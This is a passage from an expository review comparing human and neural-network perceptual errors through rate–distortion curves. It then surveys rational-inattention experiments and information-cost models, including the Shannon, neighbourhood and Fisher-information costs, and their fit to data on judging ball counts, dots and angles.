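They traced rate–distortion curves from the inferred losses, running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm at values of −s from 0.1 to 1,000. They summarised each curve by its typical slope, how much the slope varies along it (which they call curvature) and the area underneath. They interpret a steep curve with high curvature as a sign of brittle compression, in which performance holds up for a while and then collapses.

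Most of the networks had steeper and more curved lines than people did. These are some of the comparisons, each made on matched pictures:

| Network | Accuracy compared with people | Slope (people = 1) | Curvature (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, which relies on small patches of the image | 34 points lower | 2.7 | 79 |
| GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier | About equal | 2.0 | 2.1 |
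| CLIP, trained on images with captions | About equal | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | 10 points higher | 1.2 (no clear difference) | 0.8 (no clear difference) |
| A network trained on many kinds of noise | 18 points higher | 1.1 (no clear difference) | 0.7 |

The comparison with CLIP is the most interesting, because CLIP and people were about equally accurate but made different errors. The vision transformers were more accurate than people, although their results in the table look human. Once the researchers allowed for accuracy, every family of networks they compared, including the transformers, had a steeper and more curved line than humans. Training on noise made a network better than people at the task and made its line less curved than theirs.

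These results are good evidence that people and networks make different kinds of errors. I am less convinced that they show how efficiently each system compresses images. The curve depends only on the inferred loss and on how common the categories are. It describes the best that any channel could do with that loss, so it can't show how close a particular system comes to that limit.

The researchers' own control shows the problem with their use of the area as a measure of efficiency. They tested ten untrained networks, which scored 6.2%, the same as guessing. Eight of them gave the same answer to every picture. The average area for the ten networks was 0.29, and for the human observers it was 0.28.

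Neural networks also allow a check that is difficult with people, because researchers can examine their internal activity. If the inferred losses reflect how a network represents the world, categories that carry a high loss when confused should produce different internal activity. Caglar and colleagues found a correlation in the expected direction for all 15 networks they examined this way, but it was tiny, rising from 0.04 in the early layers to 0.09 in the last. The losses evidently capture only a little about the networks' internal organisation.

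Their results on noise seem to contradict Sims's. In his analysis of consonants, noise made the gradient flatter. Caglar and colleagues report that stronger degradation made the slope steeper, for people and many networks, and they cite Sims as finding the same trend. But the two analyses may measure different things, because Sims held the loss fixed across noise levels, whereas Caglar and colleagues appear to have inferred a new one from each confusion matrix. If the inferred losses get smaller as the pictures get worse, the slope can rise even while people transmit less information, because halving every loss doubles the slope. Refitting the human data with one loss for all noise levels would show whether the disagreement is real.

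## Whether accuracy rises with the stakes

Kornbrot's biased payoffs changed the direction of her listeners' errors, but the listeners could have made that change just by moving the boundaries between the keys. To find out whether payoffs affect what people take in, an experimenter needs a task where moving the boundaries wouldn't help. The simplest has two equally likely states, the same prize for naming either one correctly, and nothing for a wrong answer. Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* that the best rule is to name whichever state seems more likely, however large the prize. Accuracy should therefore rise with the prize if people weigh the effort of taking in information against the prize, but not if their noise or capacity is fixed.

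### What choices reveal about attention

An experimenter can see how often someone gave each answer in each state, but not what they noticed. The economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin worked out two conditions that such data must meet if people choose well both what to attend to and how to answer, however much effort it takes them to get information.

Caplin and Martin introduced the condition of "no improving action switches", which requires people to make good use of whatever they have learned. Across all the trials on which someone answered "A", no other answer should have earned more on average, given how often each state occurred. With two equally likely states and equal prizes, the person must answer "A" at least as often in state A as in state B, so somebody who had mixed up the two buttons would fail.

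*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) sets out a condition called "no improving attention cycles", which concerns how people divide their attention between tasks. Suppose someone does two tasks, each with two equally likely states. In the first, a correct answer earns 10 in state A and 20 in state B, and the person is right two thirds of the time in both states. In the second, a correct answer earns 10 in either state, yet the person is right three quarters of the time. They earn an average of 10 in the first task and 7.50 in the second, for a total of 17.50. If they had swapped their levels of attention between the tasks, they would have averaged 11.25 and 6.67, for a total of 17.92. Their total information cost would have been the same, because they would have learned in the same two ways, so no information cost can make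 their actual behaviour optimal.

The condition becomes very simple if each task has a single prize for a correct answer. Let the prizes be r₁ and r₂, and the accuracies P₁ and P₂. Swapping must not raise total earnings, so

r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ ≥ r₁P₂ + r₂P₁

which rearranges to (r₂ − r₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0. Accuracy must not fall when the prize rises.

Caplin and Dean prove that whenever data meet both conditions, some information cost would make the behaviour optimal. Even a person whose accuracy never changes can meet them, because the cost can be infinite for every signal except one, which amounts to the fixed noise of signal detection theory. Evidence that people choose their attention therefore has to come from changes in behaviour that fixed noise rules out.

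### Adding an option

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested whether accuracy rises with the stakes among students at Columbia and New York University. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time, and a very small number of people did. Finishing quickly didn't let anyone leave sooner, because everyone had to wait for the slowest participant. Most errors in this task therefore come from unwillingness to make the effort.

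Where the size of the prize mattered, the researchers paid in "probability points", each of which gave a 1% chance of winning a fixed sum of money. Under expected utility theory, 40 points are worth exactly eight times as much as 5 points, even to someone who dislikes risk, while $40 is worth less than eight times as much as $5 to that person.

One experiment tested Matějka and McKay's example of a helpful third option. Each screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, equally often. Option a paid 50 points in both cases. Depending on the version, option b paid 52 or 55 points with 51 red balls and 30 or 40 with 49. In half the trials, people could also choose option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51.

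Without c, looking closely is hardly worthwhile. In the version where b pays 40 or 55, someone who always knows the state averages 52.5 points, and someone who always takes a gets 50. With c available, someone who always knows the state averages 77.5 points, while someone who doesn't look still gets 50. b is then the best choice on half of the screens.

On screens with 51 red balls, the 28 participants chose b 28.3% of the time without c and 55.6% of the time with it. On screens with 49, where b was the wrong choice, its share rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%, which could easily be chance. Each of the four versions had only seven participants, but in all four, people chose b more often with c than without it, and the effect was statistically significant for 39% of the participants individually.

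In signal detection theory, adding c can't make people choose b more often. A person with fixed noise gets the same impressions as before and picks the best option for each. Some impressions that led to b may now lead to c, but an impression that led to a can't start leading to b, because b still looks worse than a. Random utility models, in which people's tastes vary from moment to moment, have the same problem, because anyone whose favourite of the three options is b must also prefer b to a.

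If c had just made b look more attractive by comparison, people should also have chosen b more often on the screens with 49 red balls. If each choice of b counts as a judgement that there are 51 red balls, the pooled figures imply that the two kinds of screen were about 1.1 standard deviations apart without c and 1.6 with it. This calculation is rough, since it treats 28 people as one, but it suggests that they could tell the screens apart better when they had more reason to.

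### Raising the prize

The experiment on prizes used the same two kinds of screen. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and 52 people answered 50 questions at each level. The researchers paid for one randomly chosen question, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest level and 19 cents at the highest.

Accuracy rose from 67% for a prize of 5 points to 71%, 72% and finally 75% for a prize of 95 points. This increase of 8 percentage points more than doubled the information in the answers, from 0.09 to 0.19 bits. Fixed noise can't explain the rise, because the states and the best rule for answering stayed the same. People were also more accurate in the first quarter of the session than later, but this can't account for the result, because the order of the prizes was random and leaving out the first quarter made no significant difference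 to the conclusions.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Some people were close to guessing at every prize, some were nearly perfect even for 5 points, and others improved a great deal as the prize rose. Tested individually, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition, 17% violated the attention condition and 2% violated the action condition. People pass this test unless their violation is statistically significant, and those who didn't respond to the prize at all would also pass.

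These figures come from the 2018 manuscript. The published article, Dean and Neligh (2023), *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, reaches the same main conclusions. The experiment on prizes is Experiment 2 in the manuscript and Experiment 1.2 in the article, with the same 52 people and the same accuracies.

### Too slow for the Shannon model

The Shannon model predicts that accuracy will rise with the prize, but it predicts far too large a rise. With two equally likely states, its choice rule gives an accuracy of P = exp(r/k) / [1 + exp(r/k)], where r is the prize and k the price of a nat of information. Solving for k gives

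k = r / ln[ P/(1 − P) ]

At 5 points, this is 5 / ln(0.67/0.33), or about 7.06 points per nat. The model has no other parameter, so its predictions for the remaining prizes follow:

| Prize (points) | Observed accuracy | k implied by that accuracy | Accuracy predicted from k = 7.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 99.7% |
| 70 | 72% | 74 | 99.995% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | 99.9999% |

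At the highest prize, the model predicts one error in about 700,000 trials, but people made one in four. Expected utility theory assumes that people value points in proportion to their number. If they don't, a single k could fit both ends of the table, but only if 95 points were worth about 1.55 times as much as 5.

A more serious worry is that the table pools people with different values of k. Suppose half have a k of 3 and half a k of 1,000. For a prize of 5 points, the first group is right 84% of the time and the second 50%, for an average of 67%. For 95 points, the first group is almost always right and the second is right 52% of the time, for an average of 76%. These averages almost exactly match the observed figures for the lowest and highest prizes, even though everyone in the example follows the Shannon model.

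Dean and Neligh therefore also tested each person separately. They took someone's accuracy at one prize, calculated what the Shannon model predicted at a higher one, and checked whether the actual accuracy differed significantly. In 66 of the 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicted, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. Twenty-one people were only too slow, 4 were only too fast, 2 were both and 21 were neither. Dean's lecture, which compares just the lowest and highest prizes, gives 44% as too slow and 19% as too fast.

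So pooling isn't the whole explanation, but the model fails less completely than the table suggests. Most of the 221 comparisons showed no significant departure, although 50 trials per prize can detect only large ones. The same averaging problem can arise within one person. If some arrangements of balls are much easier than others, or if someone's concentration varies, their accuracy will respond to the prize more slowly than a constant k allows. Dean and Neligh reply that with 100 balls in random positions, the arrangements shouldn't vary much in difficulty. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address varying concentration.

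They also tried other information costs, including one that raises mutual information to a power, so that each additional bit can cost more than the last. A power of 4.23 fits the pooled data best, and far better than the Shannon model's power of 1. At 4.23, taking in twice as much information costs about 19 times as much. A very high power would act almost like a fixed capacity, with the cost near zero up to some point and prohibitive beyond it. The pooled data therefore fall somewhere between the two versions of rational inattention, a constant cost per bit and a fixed capacity. At the individual level, this cost or a similarly flexible one best fits 42% of people, the Shannon model best fits 29%, and the other 29% seem not to have looked at all.

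### When one state becomes more common

Under the Shannon model, people should be equally sure of an "A" answer whatever the prior, until the prior exceeds that level of confidence and they stop looking. This prediction about rare states can also be tested.

Dean and Neligh tested this on 54 people with screens of 47 or 53 red balls, where one of the two screens appeared 50%, 60%, 75% or 85% of the time. They used the even-odds trials to estimate how sure each person's answers were, and from that, who should stop looking when one screen was more common. Among those who should have stopped, 35% always gave the common answer at 60%, 27% at 75% and 29% at 85%. Among those who should have kept looking, the figures were 0%, 7% and 13%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have stopped kept giving both answers. People who should have kept looking did stay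 about equally sure of their answers, and only one of six comparisons showed a difference even at the lenient 10% significance level.

The people who gave only one answer are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Suppose an observer with fixed noise is right 60% of the time at even odds. At a prior of 75%, this observer would need such strong evidence to give the rarer answer that they would have about an even chance of never giving it in 50 trials. Someone who never gives the rarer answer may therefore have stopped looking, or may still be looking but seldom see strong enough evidence to give it.

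### A test of fixed capacity

A rise in accuracy with the prize is also evidence against a fixed capacity. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in January 2025) turns this into a general test. Its condition, "no improving switches", is that nobody could have earned more in one task by learning about the state as they did in another. If the same ways of learning are always available and none carries a penalty, a person should already be using the best one for each task.

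The worked example uses the 5-point and 40-point questions about red and blue balls. On the 5-point questions, people earned an average of 3.34 points per question. They would have earned 3.55 with the accuracy they showed on the 40-point questions. They evidently could have done better on the 5-point questions, so the data violate the condition.

The same data do satisfy the condition on attention cycles. If participants had answered the 40-point questions only as accurately as the 5-point ones, their earnings on the 40-point questions would have fallen from 28.4 to 26.8 points, so swapping the two levels of accuracy would have lost more points than it gained. When information takes effort to acquire, a person may sensibly put less effort into questions worth fewer points.

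The test doesn't depend on how one measures capacity. It covers a limit on mutual information, as in Christopher A. Sims's 2003 paper, as well as efficient coding with a fixed budget of precision and the single noisy signal of signal detection theory. Caplin and colleagues applied it to five tasks from earlier experiments:

| Task | Accuracy at the lowest stakes | Accuracy at the highest stakes | Fixed capacity rejected? |
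|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more red or blue balls? | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 83% | 84% | No |
| Do more of the shapes have seven or nine sides? | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Which of five angles is this? | 45% | 44% | No |

The figures for dots and angles compare the lowest and highest quarters of the prizes. The equation task, which Dean and Neligh added in the published article, provides little evidence for or against an effect of stakes, because people were already right more than 80% of the time for the smallest prize and had little room to improve.

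A learner with fixed abilities can also violate the condition by using them badly, because the condition assumes that people make the best use of what they can do. Caplin and colleagues mention a machine-learning algorithm for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that failed the test when researchers varied the loss function used to train it. Saving effort was presumably not the reason. In the human data on red and blue balls, though, the failures all run in one direction. In all six comparisons, people would have earned more at the lower prize with the accuracy they showed at the higher one, and in none would they have earned more at the higher prize with the accuracy they showed at the lower one. Careless use of a fixed capacity would produce this pattern only if people were more careless when less was at stake, which is hard to distinguish from putting in effort to get information.

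### Dots and angles

The dot and angle tasks come from Dewan and Neligh (2020), *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*. The same 81 people did both tasks, with no time limit. Each task had 100 questions, each with a different prize, from 1 to 100 points towards a sum of $10 or $20. The prize appeared in large figures for three seconds before each question.

On the questions about dots, accuracy rose from 48% in the lowest quarter of prizes to 54%, 64% and then 71% in the highest. On the questions about angles, it stayed roughly flat, at 45%, 44%, 46% and 44%. There were as many questions about angles as about dots, so an effect anywhere near as large would have been obvious.

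Caplin and colleagues suggest that judging angles is so hard that extra effort makes no difference, and point out that people also responded less to the prize in the harder versions of the shapes task. But difficulty can't be the main reason here, because for the smallest prizes the same people found the two tasks about equally hard, with 48% correct on one and 45% on the other. A better explanation is that people can count the dots if they want to be surer of the number, while someone unsure whether an angle is 40 or 45 degrees can only look at it again. It is also possible that more effort would have helped with the angles, but not enough to be worth it for these prizes.

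The results for individuals fit this explanation. In the dots task, 70 of the 81 people showed no significant violation of the conditions on actions and attention, and 42 of those 70 became more accurate as the prize rose. Dewan and Neligh then compared how well several information costs fitted those 42 people. The Shannon model fitted 19 of them best, which was better than it did with the red and blue balls. A fixed cost, under which a person has one level of accuracy below some prize and a higher one above it, fitted another 10 best. Someone who glances at the screen for small prizes and counts the dots for large ones would behave this way. A more flexible version of the Shannon cost fitted 7 best, and a cost of making a normally distributed signal more precise fitted the other 6.

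Jumps in accuracy may be even more common than that, since the data didn't rule out a sudden jump for 29 of the 42 people. But a jump was the test's starting assumption, and rejecting it required strong evidence, so many of the 29 may have improved gradually.

These experiments show that people choose how much to find out when they have time and a method that works better with more effort. They are weaker evidence about perception in the narrower sense, because a larger prize could raise accuracy by leading people to look for longer and collect more information, even if each glance is as noisy as before. Dean and Neligh say they weren't studying hard limits on perceptual ability, which many psychologists study.

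Kornbrot's tones seem more like the angles than the dots, because her listeners heard each tone for one second and had nothing to count. A fixed capacity may therefore be a good approximation for many of the identification experiments that Chris R. Sims reanalysed, even though it fails for the red and blue balls. Repeating Kornbrot's neutral condition with all the payoffs multiplied by ten would test this. If capacity is fixed, listeners should confuse the tones as often as before.

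## Why errors depend on nearness when payoffs do not

The Shannon model overstates how strongly people respond to prizes. It fails more clearly when the prize stays the same and only the state changes. Someone who has to say whether most of 100 balls are red will find the task easier with 60 red balls than with 51, even if a correct answer earns $10 either way. The model predicts that people will make mistakes equally often in both cases.

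### Equal payoffs, equal errors

The prediction follows directly from the choice rule. Take two states, x and x′, in which each answer earns the same amount, so that u(x, y) = u(x′, y) for every answer y. Then

p(y|x) = p(y) exp(u(x, y)/k) / Σ p(z) exp(u(x, z)/k)

= p(y) exp(u(x′, y)/k) / Σ p(z) exp(u(x′, z)/k) = p(y|x′)

where the sums run over all answers z. The state enters the rule only through its payoffs, so two states with the same payoffs must produce the same behaviour, however alike or different they look.

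Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression, since one can merge, or compress, the two states into one without changing what the agent does. They treat it as the key axiom of the Shannon model. The version published in 2022 (abstract on Dean's website) pins down the Shannon model with two axioms. One has the plainer name "Only Payoffs Matter". The other is that people who keep looking stay equally sure of their answers when the prior changes.

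If the payoff depends only on which side of a threshold the state lies, the Shannon model predicts a psychometric curve with a single step. Suppose the prize is $10, k is $10 per nat and the two sides are equally likely. The agent says "mostly red" 27% of the time for every number of red balls up to 50, and 73% of the time for every number above 50. The model makes the answers random, unlike the partitions that Woodford criticised, but in this task it doesn't make their probabilities change gradually.

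Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, uses four equally likely screens, showing 40, 49, 51 or 60 red balls, to explain why errors depend on nearness when payoffs do not. The entropy of the screen is the uncertainty about which colour is in the majority plus the uncertainty about the exact number that remains once that colour is known. Only the majority colour affects the payoff. Someone who does better with 40 red balls than with 49 is partly learning the exact number, which under the Shannon model takes attention without raising the payoff.

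Suppose an observer is right 90% of the time when the screen shows 40 or 60 red balls and 60% of the time when it shows 49 or 51, for an average of 75%. The answers carry 0.28 bits of information about the screen, of which 0.19 concern the majority colour and 0.09 the exact number. If all 0.28 bits had concerned the colour, the observer would have been right 80% of the time on every screen.

The problem arises whether capacity is fixed or has a price, since both versions lead to the same choice rule. Raising mutual information to a power, which helped to fit the weak response to prizes, doesn't help here either. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) note in *Modeling information acquisition* that the Csiszár information costs, a wider family, have the same invariance.

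### Screens with 41 to 60 red balls

Dean and Neligh tested the prediction on 23 people at New York University. Each screen again showed 100 red and blue balls, and people said whether more than 50 were red. A correct answer earned $10 if the researchers drew that question for payment. The task had four versions, with 50 questions each. In the narrowest version, the number of red balls was equally likely to be any number from 47 to 54, and in the widest, any number from 41 to 60.

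People made more mistakes near the threshold in all four versions. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each ball by which the more common colour exceeded 50 (p < 0.001). At that rate, accuracy would be about 29 points higher with 60 red balls on the screen than with 51, whereas the Shannon model predicts no difference. These figures come from the 2018 manuscript. Dean and Neligh still conclude in the abstract of their 2023 article that some states are harder to distinguish than others.

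With only 23 people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is unsurprising. Dewan and Neligh also found violations of invariance under compression in a different perceptual task. The effect also appears when people compare numbers. Hébert and Woodford describe a classic experiment in which people had to say quickly whether a two-digit number was larger or smaller than a reference number such as 65. They were slower and made more mistakes when the number was close to 65, and whether the first digit was the same did not fully explain this. The numerals were easy to read, so the difficulty seems to have come from the similarity of the quantities.

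The Shannon model goes wrong with the balls because it assumes that a bit of information is equally hard to get whatever question it helps answer, including "Are most of the balls red?" But people can answer that question only by looking at individual balls. Someone who looked at 25 of the balls at random and went with the majority would be right about 55% of the time with 51 red balls and 88% of the time with 60. Dean and Neligh mention a restricted Shannon model, in which people have to learn about each ball separately, as a possible explanation of their data, but they leave it for future research.

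The person who always looks at 25 balls also fits signal detection theory, with noise from sampling, so the many-state experiment doesn't favor rational inattention over fixed noise. It does count against the version of rational inattention in which similarity has no effect on cost. A satisfactory theory of how people judge these screens has to explain both the effect of nearness and the rise in accuracy with the prize. Fixed noise can't produce that rise.

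### Charging more to separate neighbours

Hébert and Woodford keep the idea that people weigh payoffs against an information cost, but they measure that cost differently. They divide the states into overlapping neighbourhoods, each containing states that are hard to tell apart. For each neighbourhood, they measure how much a signal reveals about which state in it has occurred. The total cost is the sum of these amounts, weighted by how likely each neighbourhood is and how hard its states are to distinguish.

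The main assumption is about the cost of signals that pick out one or two states from all the rest. Suppose one signal picks out 51 red balls, another picks out 52, and a third picks out "51 or 52" without separating the two. If 51 and 52 share a neighbourhood, the third signal must cost less than the first two together, because it avoids the hard comparison between 51 and 52. If the two numbers share no neighbourhood, as with 41 and 60, the combined signal must cost exactly as much as the two separate signals. If all the states belong to one neighbourhood and the measure of information is Shannon's, the cost is mutual information again.

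In the simplest arrangement for numbers of balls, each pair of adjacent numbers is a neighbourhood. Suppose someone says "mostly red" 25% of the time for every number up to 50 and 75% of the time from 51 upwards. This person separates only one pair, 50 and 51, but does so sharply, which takes 0.19 bits within that pair. Now suppose the share of "mostly red" answers climbs by 10 points at a time, from 25% at 48 to 75% at 53. The person now separates five pairs, but each takes less than 0.01 bits, for a total of 0.04. If the screens show from 46 to 55 red balls, the gradual curve lowers average accuracy from 75% to 69%, but reduces the bits needed by about four fifths. The person could use the saved bits to become more accurate on screens further from the boundary between 50 and 51.

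Dean and Neligh fitted a version of the neighbourhood model with one neighbourhood for each adjacent pair of states and another containing every state. On the many-state data, it scored 326 on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, against 485 for the Shannon model. A neighbourhood model also best described 73% of the individuals, while the Shannon model best described 17%. The remaining 9% seemed not to have paid attention.

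Neighbourhoods do nothing about the weak response to prizes. In the prize experiment, the only possible numbers were 49 and 51, which aren't adjacent, so this version of the model behaves just like the Shannon model. Dean and Neligh therefore also tried combining neighbourhoods with more flexible costs. One raises the information in each neighbourhood to a power, and another replaces entropy with an adjustable measure called generalised entropy. Here are the scores for fitting both experiments at once, in the 2018 manuscript and in Dean's lecture of 2022 (lower is better):

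| Model | Manuscript | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1,689 | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods | 1,690 | 738 |
| Neighbourhoods, raised to a power | 670 | 447 |
| Neighbourhoods, generalised entropy | 647 | 421 |

In both sets of results, the best models allow for nearness as well as a weaker response to prizes. The parameter estimates are much less stable. In the neighbourhood model without a flexible response, the estimated cost parameter for separating adjacent numbers rose from 0.38 in the manuscript to 23.93 in the lecture, while the parameter for the neighbourhood containing every state fell from 25.08 to 3.24. Neither set of estimates supports strong conclusions.

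### The Fisher-information cost

Many states, such as loudness or length, vary continuously. Hébert and Woodford work out what happens to their cost when the states lie on a line and the steps between them become very small. For two answers, let ψ(x) be the height of the psychometric curve at x, meaning the probability of answering "more" in state x, and let ψ′(x) be its slope. The cost becomes

c ∫ p(x) ψ′(x)² / [ ψ(x) (1 − ψ(x)) ] dx

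where c sets the overall price and p(x) is the prior. The fraction is the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much a person's answers would reveal about a small change in the state. It is large where the curve is steep. It also counts a given change for more when one answer is nearly certain, since a rise from 1% to 2% is easier to detect in a long run of answers than a rise from 50% to 51%. And because the prior weights the cost, a steep curve is cheap in a region where states rarely fall.

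The squared slope rules out jumps. Suppose the curve makes most of its climb within a band around the threshold. Halving the band's width doubles the slope and quadruples its square, but over half the distance, so the cost doubles. As the width approaches zero, the cost grows without limit, while the benefit of narrowing the band further shrinks because hardly any states are left in it to get wrong.

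The same reasoning gives a rough rule for how the curve changes with the prize. The earnings lost in the band are proportional to r × w, where r is the prize and w is the band's width, while the information cost is proportional to c/w. Their sum is smallest when w is proportional to √(c/r), so once prizes are large enough to make the band narrow, quadrupling the prize halves its width. Under the Shannon model, by contrast, the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially with the prize.

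A similar difference appears when people give estimates, such as the length of a line. Hébert and Woodford show that the Fisher-information cost of a normally distributed signal is proportional to its precision, whereas under mutual information it is proportional to the logarithm of precision. If every loss becomes four times as large, a person who is already looking should cut the remaining variance to a quarter under mutual information, but only to a half under the Fisher-information cost. An experimenter could check this without using a threshold.

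Whether the curve jumps also matters in economics. Hébert and Woodford discuss a currency peg that breaks if enough traders attack it. The weaker the currency, the fewer attackers it takes. Suppose traders attack 10% of the time when they should hold off and 90% of the time when they should attack, with a jump in between. Then the peg could break at any level of weakness where the share of attackers needed is between 10% and 90%, because traders who expect it to break there will break it. If the share of attackers rises gradually, it must equal the share needed at the point where the peg breaks. Under mild conditions there is only one such point, so the theory predicts when the peg will break. In laboratory versions of these games, the share of people who attack changes gradually.

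### When the curve is S-shaped

A curve without jumps could still have an odd shape. Hébert and Woodford proved that if "more" is the worse answer below a threshold and the better one above it, the optimal curve rises throughout, unless the person always gives the same answer. The curve gets steeper at the low end and flatter at the high end, but they did not rule out that it alternates between steepening and flattening in the middle.

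*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang 2025) closes this gap when all states are equally likely. If the advantage of answering "more" never falls as the state increases, and the person doesn't always give the same answer, the curve switches from steepening to flattening exactly once. A fixed prize for being on the correct side of a threshold meets the first condition.

Zhang replaces ψ with an angle w, defined by ψ = (1 + sin w)/2, so that the Fisher information becomes the squared slope of w. The condition for the best curve is then the equation of motion for a weight on a rigid rod, without gravity, pushed by a horizontal force. The state corresponds to time and the payoff difference to the force, which pushes one way below the threshold and the other way above it. The weight has to start and finish at rest, so it speeds up and then slows down without turning back.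 This is why the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Zhang also proves that larger stakes make the curve steeper at the threshold and bring accuracy closer to 100% everywhere else, provided that the payoffs are symmetric around the threshold. To show how this would look in an experiment, Zhang simulated 100 answers at each of 19 stimulus levels and fitted the kind of curve that psychologists commonly use. It has one parameter for steepness and others for the error rates that remain at the extremes:

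| Payoff at stake | Steepness | Errors at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.8 | 21% |
| 40 | 9.1 | 10% |
| 80 | 11.6 | 3% |
| 160 | 15.8 | 1% |

Making the payoff eight times as large doubles the steepness and nearly eliminates the errors at the extremes. The simulated answers came from the model itself, so these numbers illustrate the theory but aren't evidence for it. Repeating the many-state experiment with several prizes would test it. The test would be demanding because the same value of c would have to account for the changes in both the steepness and the errors at the extremes.

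The S-shape alone is weak support for the Fisher-information cost because many other models also produce it, including signal detection theory with normal noise. Psychologists have been fitting such curves for decades. Zhang's result removes an objection to rational inattention but gives little reason to prefer it to other models.

### Other prices for similarity

In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) derive a different cost by assuming that a more informative signal costs more, that two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a signal that arrives only half the time costs half as much. Mutual information violates the assumption about independent signals. With two equally likely states, a signal that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits, but a second, independent signal of the same quality adds only 0.14 because it partly repeats the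 first. The Shannon model therefore assigns the second signal a lower cost, although it may take just as much effort.

The cost function that satisfies the assumptions of Pomatto and colleagues is a weighted sum over pairs of states. For each pair i and j, it measures how strongly the signal would favour i over j, on average, when i is true, and multiplies this by a weight β_ij. A higher weight makes the pair harder to tell apart, so the weights can make 50 and 51 red balls harder to distinguish than 41 and 60. However, the assumptions do not specify the weights.

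This approach is more similar to Hébert and Woodford's than it appears. Zhang shows that the Fisher-information cost is the limit of a similar sum over pairs of states, weighted by the prior, when only adjacent pairs have positive weights and each weight is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the two states. The many-state experiment can't distinguish between the two approaches. It shows that the theory needs some measure of similarity, but there are several others, including Walker-Jones's own cost and the "nested entropies" of Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto.

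Walker-Jones points out that unequal difficulty in learning about the options can cause another kind of systematic error. Suppose an investor is choosing between a local business and a foreign one, each equally likely to be good or bad, and can learn about the local one more easily. The investor should then give more attention to the local business. As a result, the investor will tend to pick the local business when both are good, having noticed its quality, and the foreign one when both are bad. The two businesses are worth the same in each case, so an outsider who ignored the difference in difficulty would conclude that the investor cared more about quality in local businesses.

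### Whose loss counts

Christopher A. Sims and Chris R. Sims both use mutual information, but their accounts differ on the red and blue balls. If the task's payoffs are the only loss, as in economics, nearness has no effect. But the loss that Chris R. Sims infers from people's confusions can include a perceptual loss, a penalty for mistaking 51 for 60 that applies in every task, whatever the experimenter pays. Such a loss might reflect the needs of everyday life, where large misjudgements usually do more harm than small ones. Explaining D.P.'s confusions between neighbouring tones under Kornbrot's neutral payoffs also required something like it.

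A standing loss produces a gradient, but the result depends on how it combines with the payoffs. The most obvious method is to add the two and apply the choice rule. If the two answers are equally common overall, the odds of a correct answer at distance m from the threshold are then

P/(1 − P) = exp(r/k + bm)

where r is the prize and b is the strength of the standing loss. Accuracy now improves with distance, but the jump is still there. If r/k = 1, a person is right 73% of the time even in states that are barely on one side of the threshold, so the curve leaps from 27% to 73% as the state crosses it.

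Perception has to come before the payoffs if the theory is to avoid the jump. Suppose a person perceives the number of red balls through a channel that minimises the standing loss alone, and then answers according to the number perceived. If each additional ball of error makes a misperception 0.8 times as likely, the person gets 44% of screens with 51 red balls wrong but only 6% of those with 60 (ignoring the ends of the range). The curve is smooth, as in experiments, but the payoffs no longer influence what the person perceives. The theory then makes much the same predictions as signal detection theory with fixed noise. To explain why accuracy rises with the prize, it must also assume that people can increase their capacity when the prize is larger.

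A distance-sensitive information cost gives a more unified explanation of both findings. On this account, the only losses from errors are those set by the task's payoffs, the cost of telling stimuli apart depends on their similarity, and people choose how much of that cost to incur. This could also explain why D.P. confuses neighbouring tones, without assuming that confusing distant tones is worse. It seems the better explanation for tasks where people can look for as long as they like. For brief tones, where effort may make little difference, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

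A single table of answers can't distinguish a distance-sensitive cost from a standing perceptual loss, because Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli's theorem guarantees that some loss will fit the table under mutual information. Changing the task could distinguish them. Suppose people spend an hour judging whether there are more than 45 red balls on a screen and then, just after a screen disappears, are asked whether it showed more than 55. If the cost is distance-sensitive, they will have concentrated on the numbers around 45 and should do badly on the surprise question. If there is a standing perceptual loss, they should do about as well around 55 as around 45, since they perceive all numbers equally well.

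All these theories take similarity as given. Hébert and Woodford treat the neighbourhoods as part of the situation, and they suggest borrowing the scales that psychologists construct so that equal steps are equally hard to notice. Pomatto and colleagues do not specify the weights. A standing loss has to come from the organism's needs, which are harder to measure than its ability to tell two stimuli apart. Borrowing a scale isn't circular if the scale comes from one task and predicts errors in another, but it doesn't explain why 51 red balls look so much like 52. Sampling does explain this for a person who looks at 25 balls and goes with the majority, because the two screens produce almost the same samples.

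## Efficient coding and evidence accumulation

Efficient coding in the narrow sense gives one reason why some stimuli are harder to tell apart than others. A sensory system has a limited range of responses, so it works better if it devotes most of that range to common stimuli, even if it then distinguishes rare ones less precisely. Woodford cites Simon Laughlin's recordings from a cell in the blowfly's eye. The cell's response rose most steeply over the contrast levels most common in the fly's surroundings. Evidence accumulation is a separate theory that attributes errors to limited time, because people gather noisy evidence only until they have enough to answer.

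### How common values can repel

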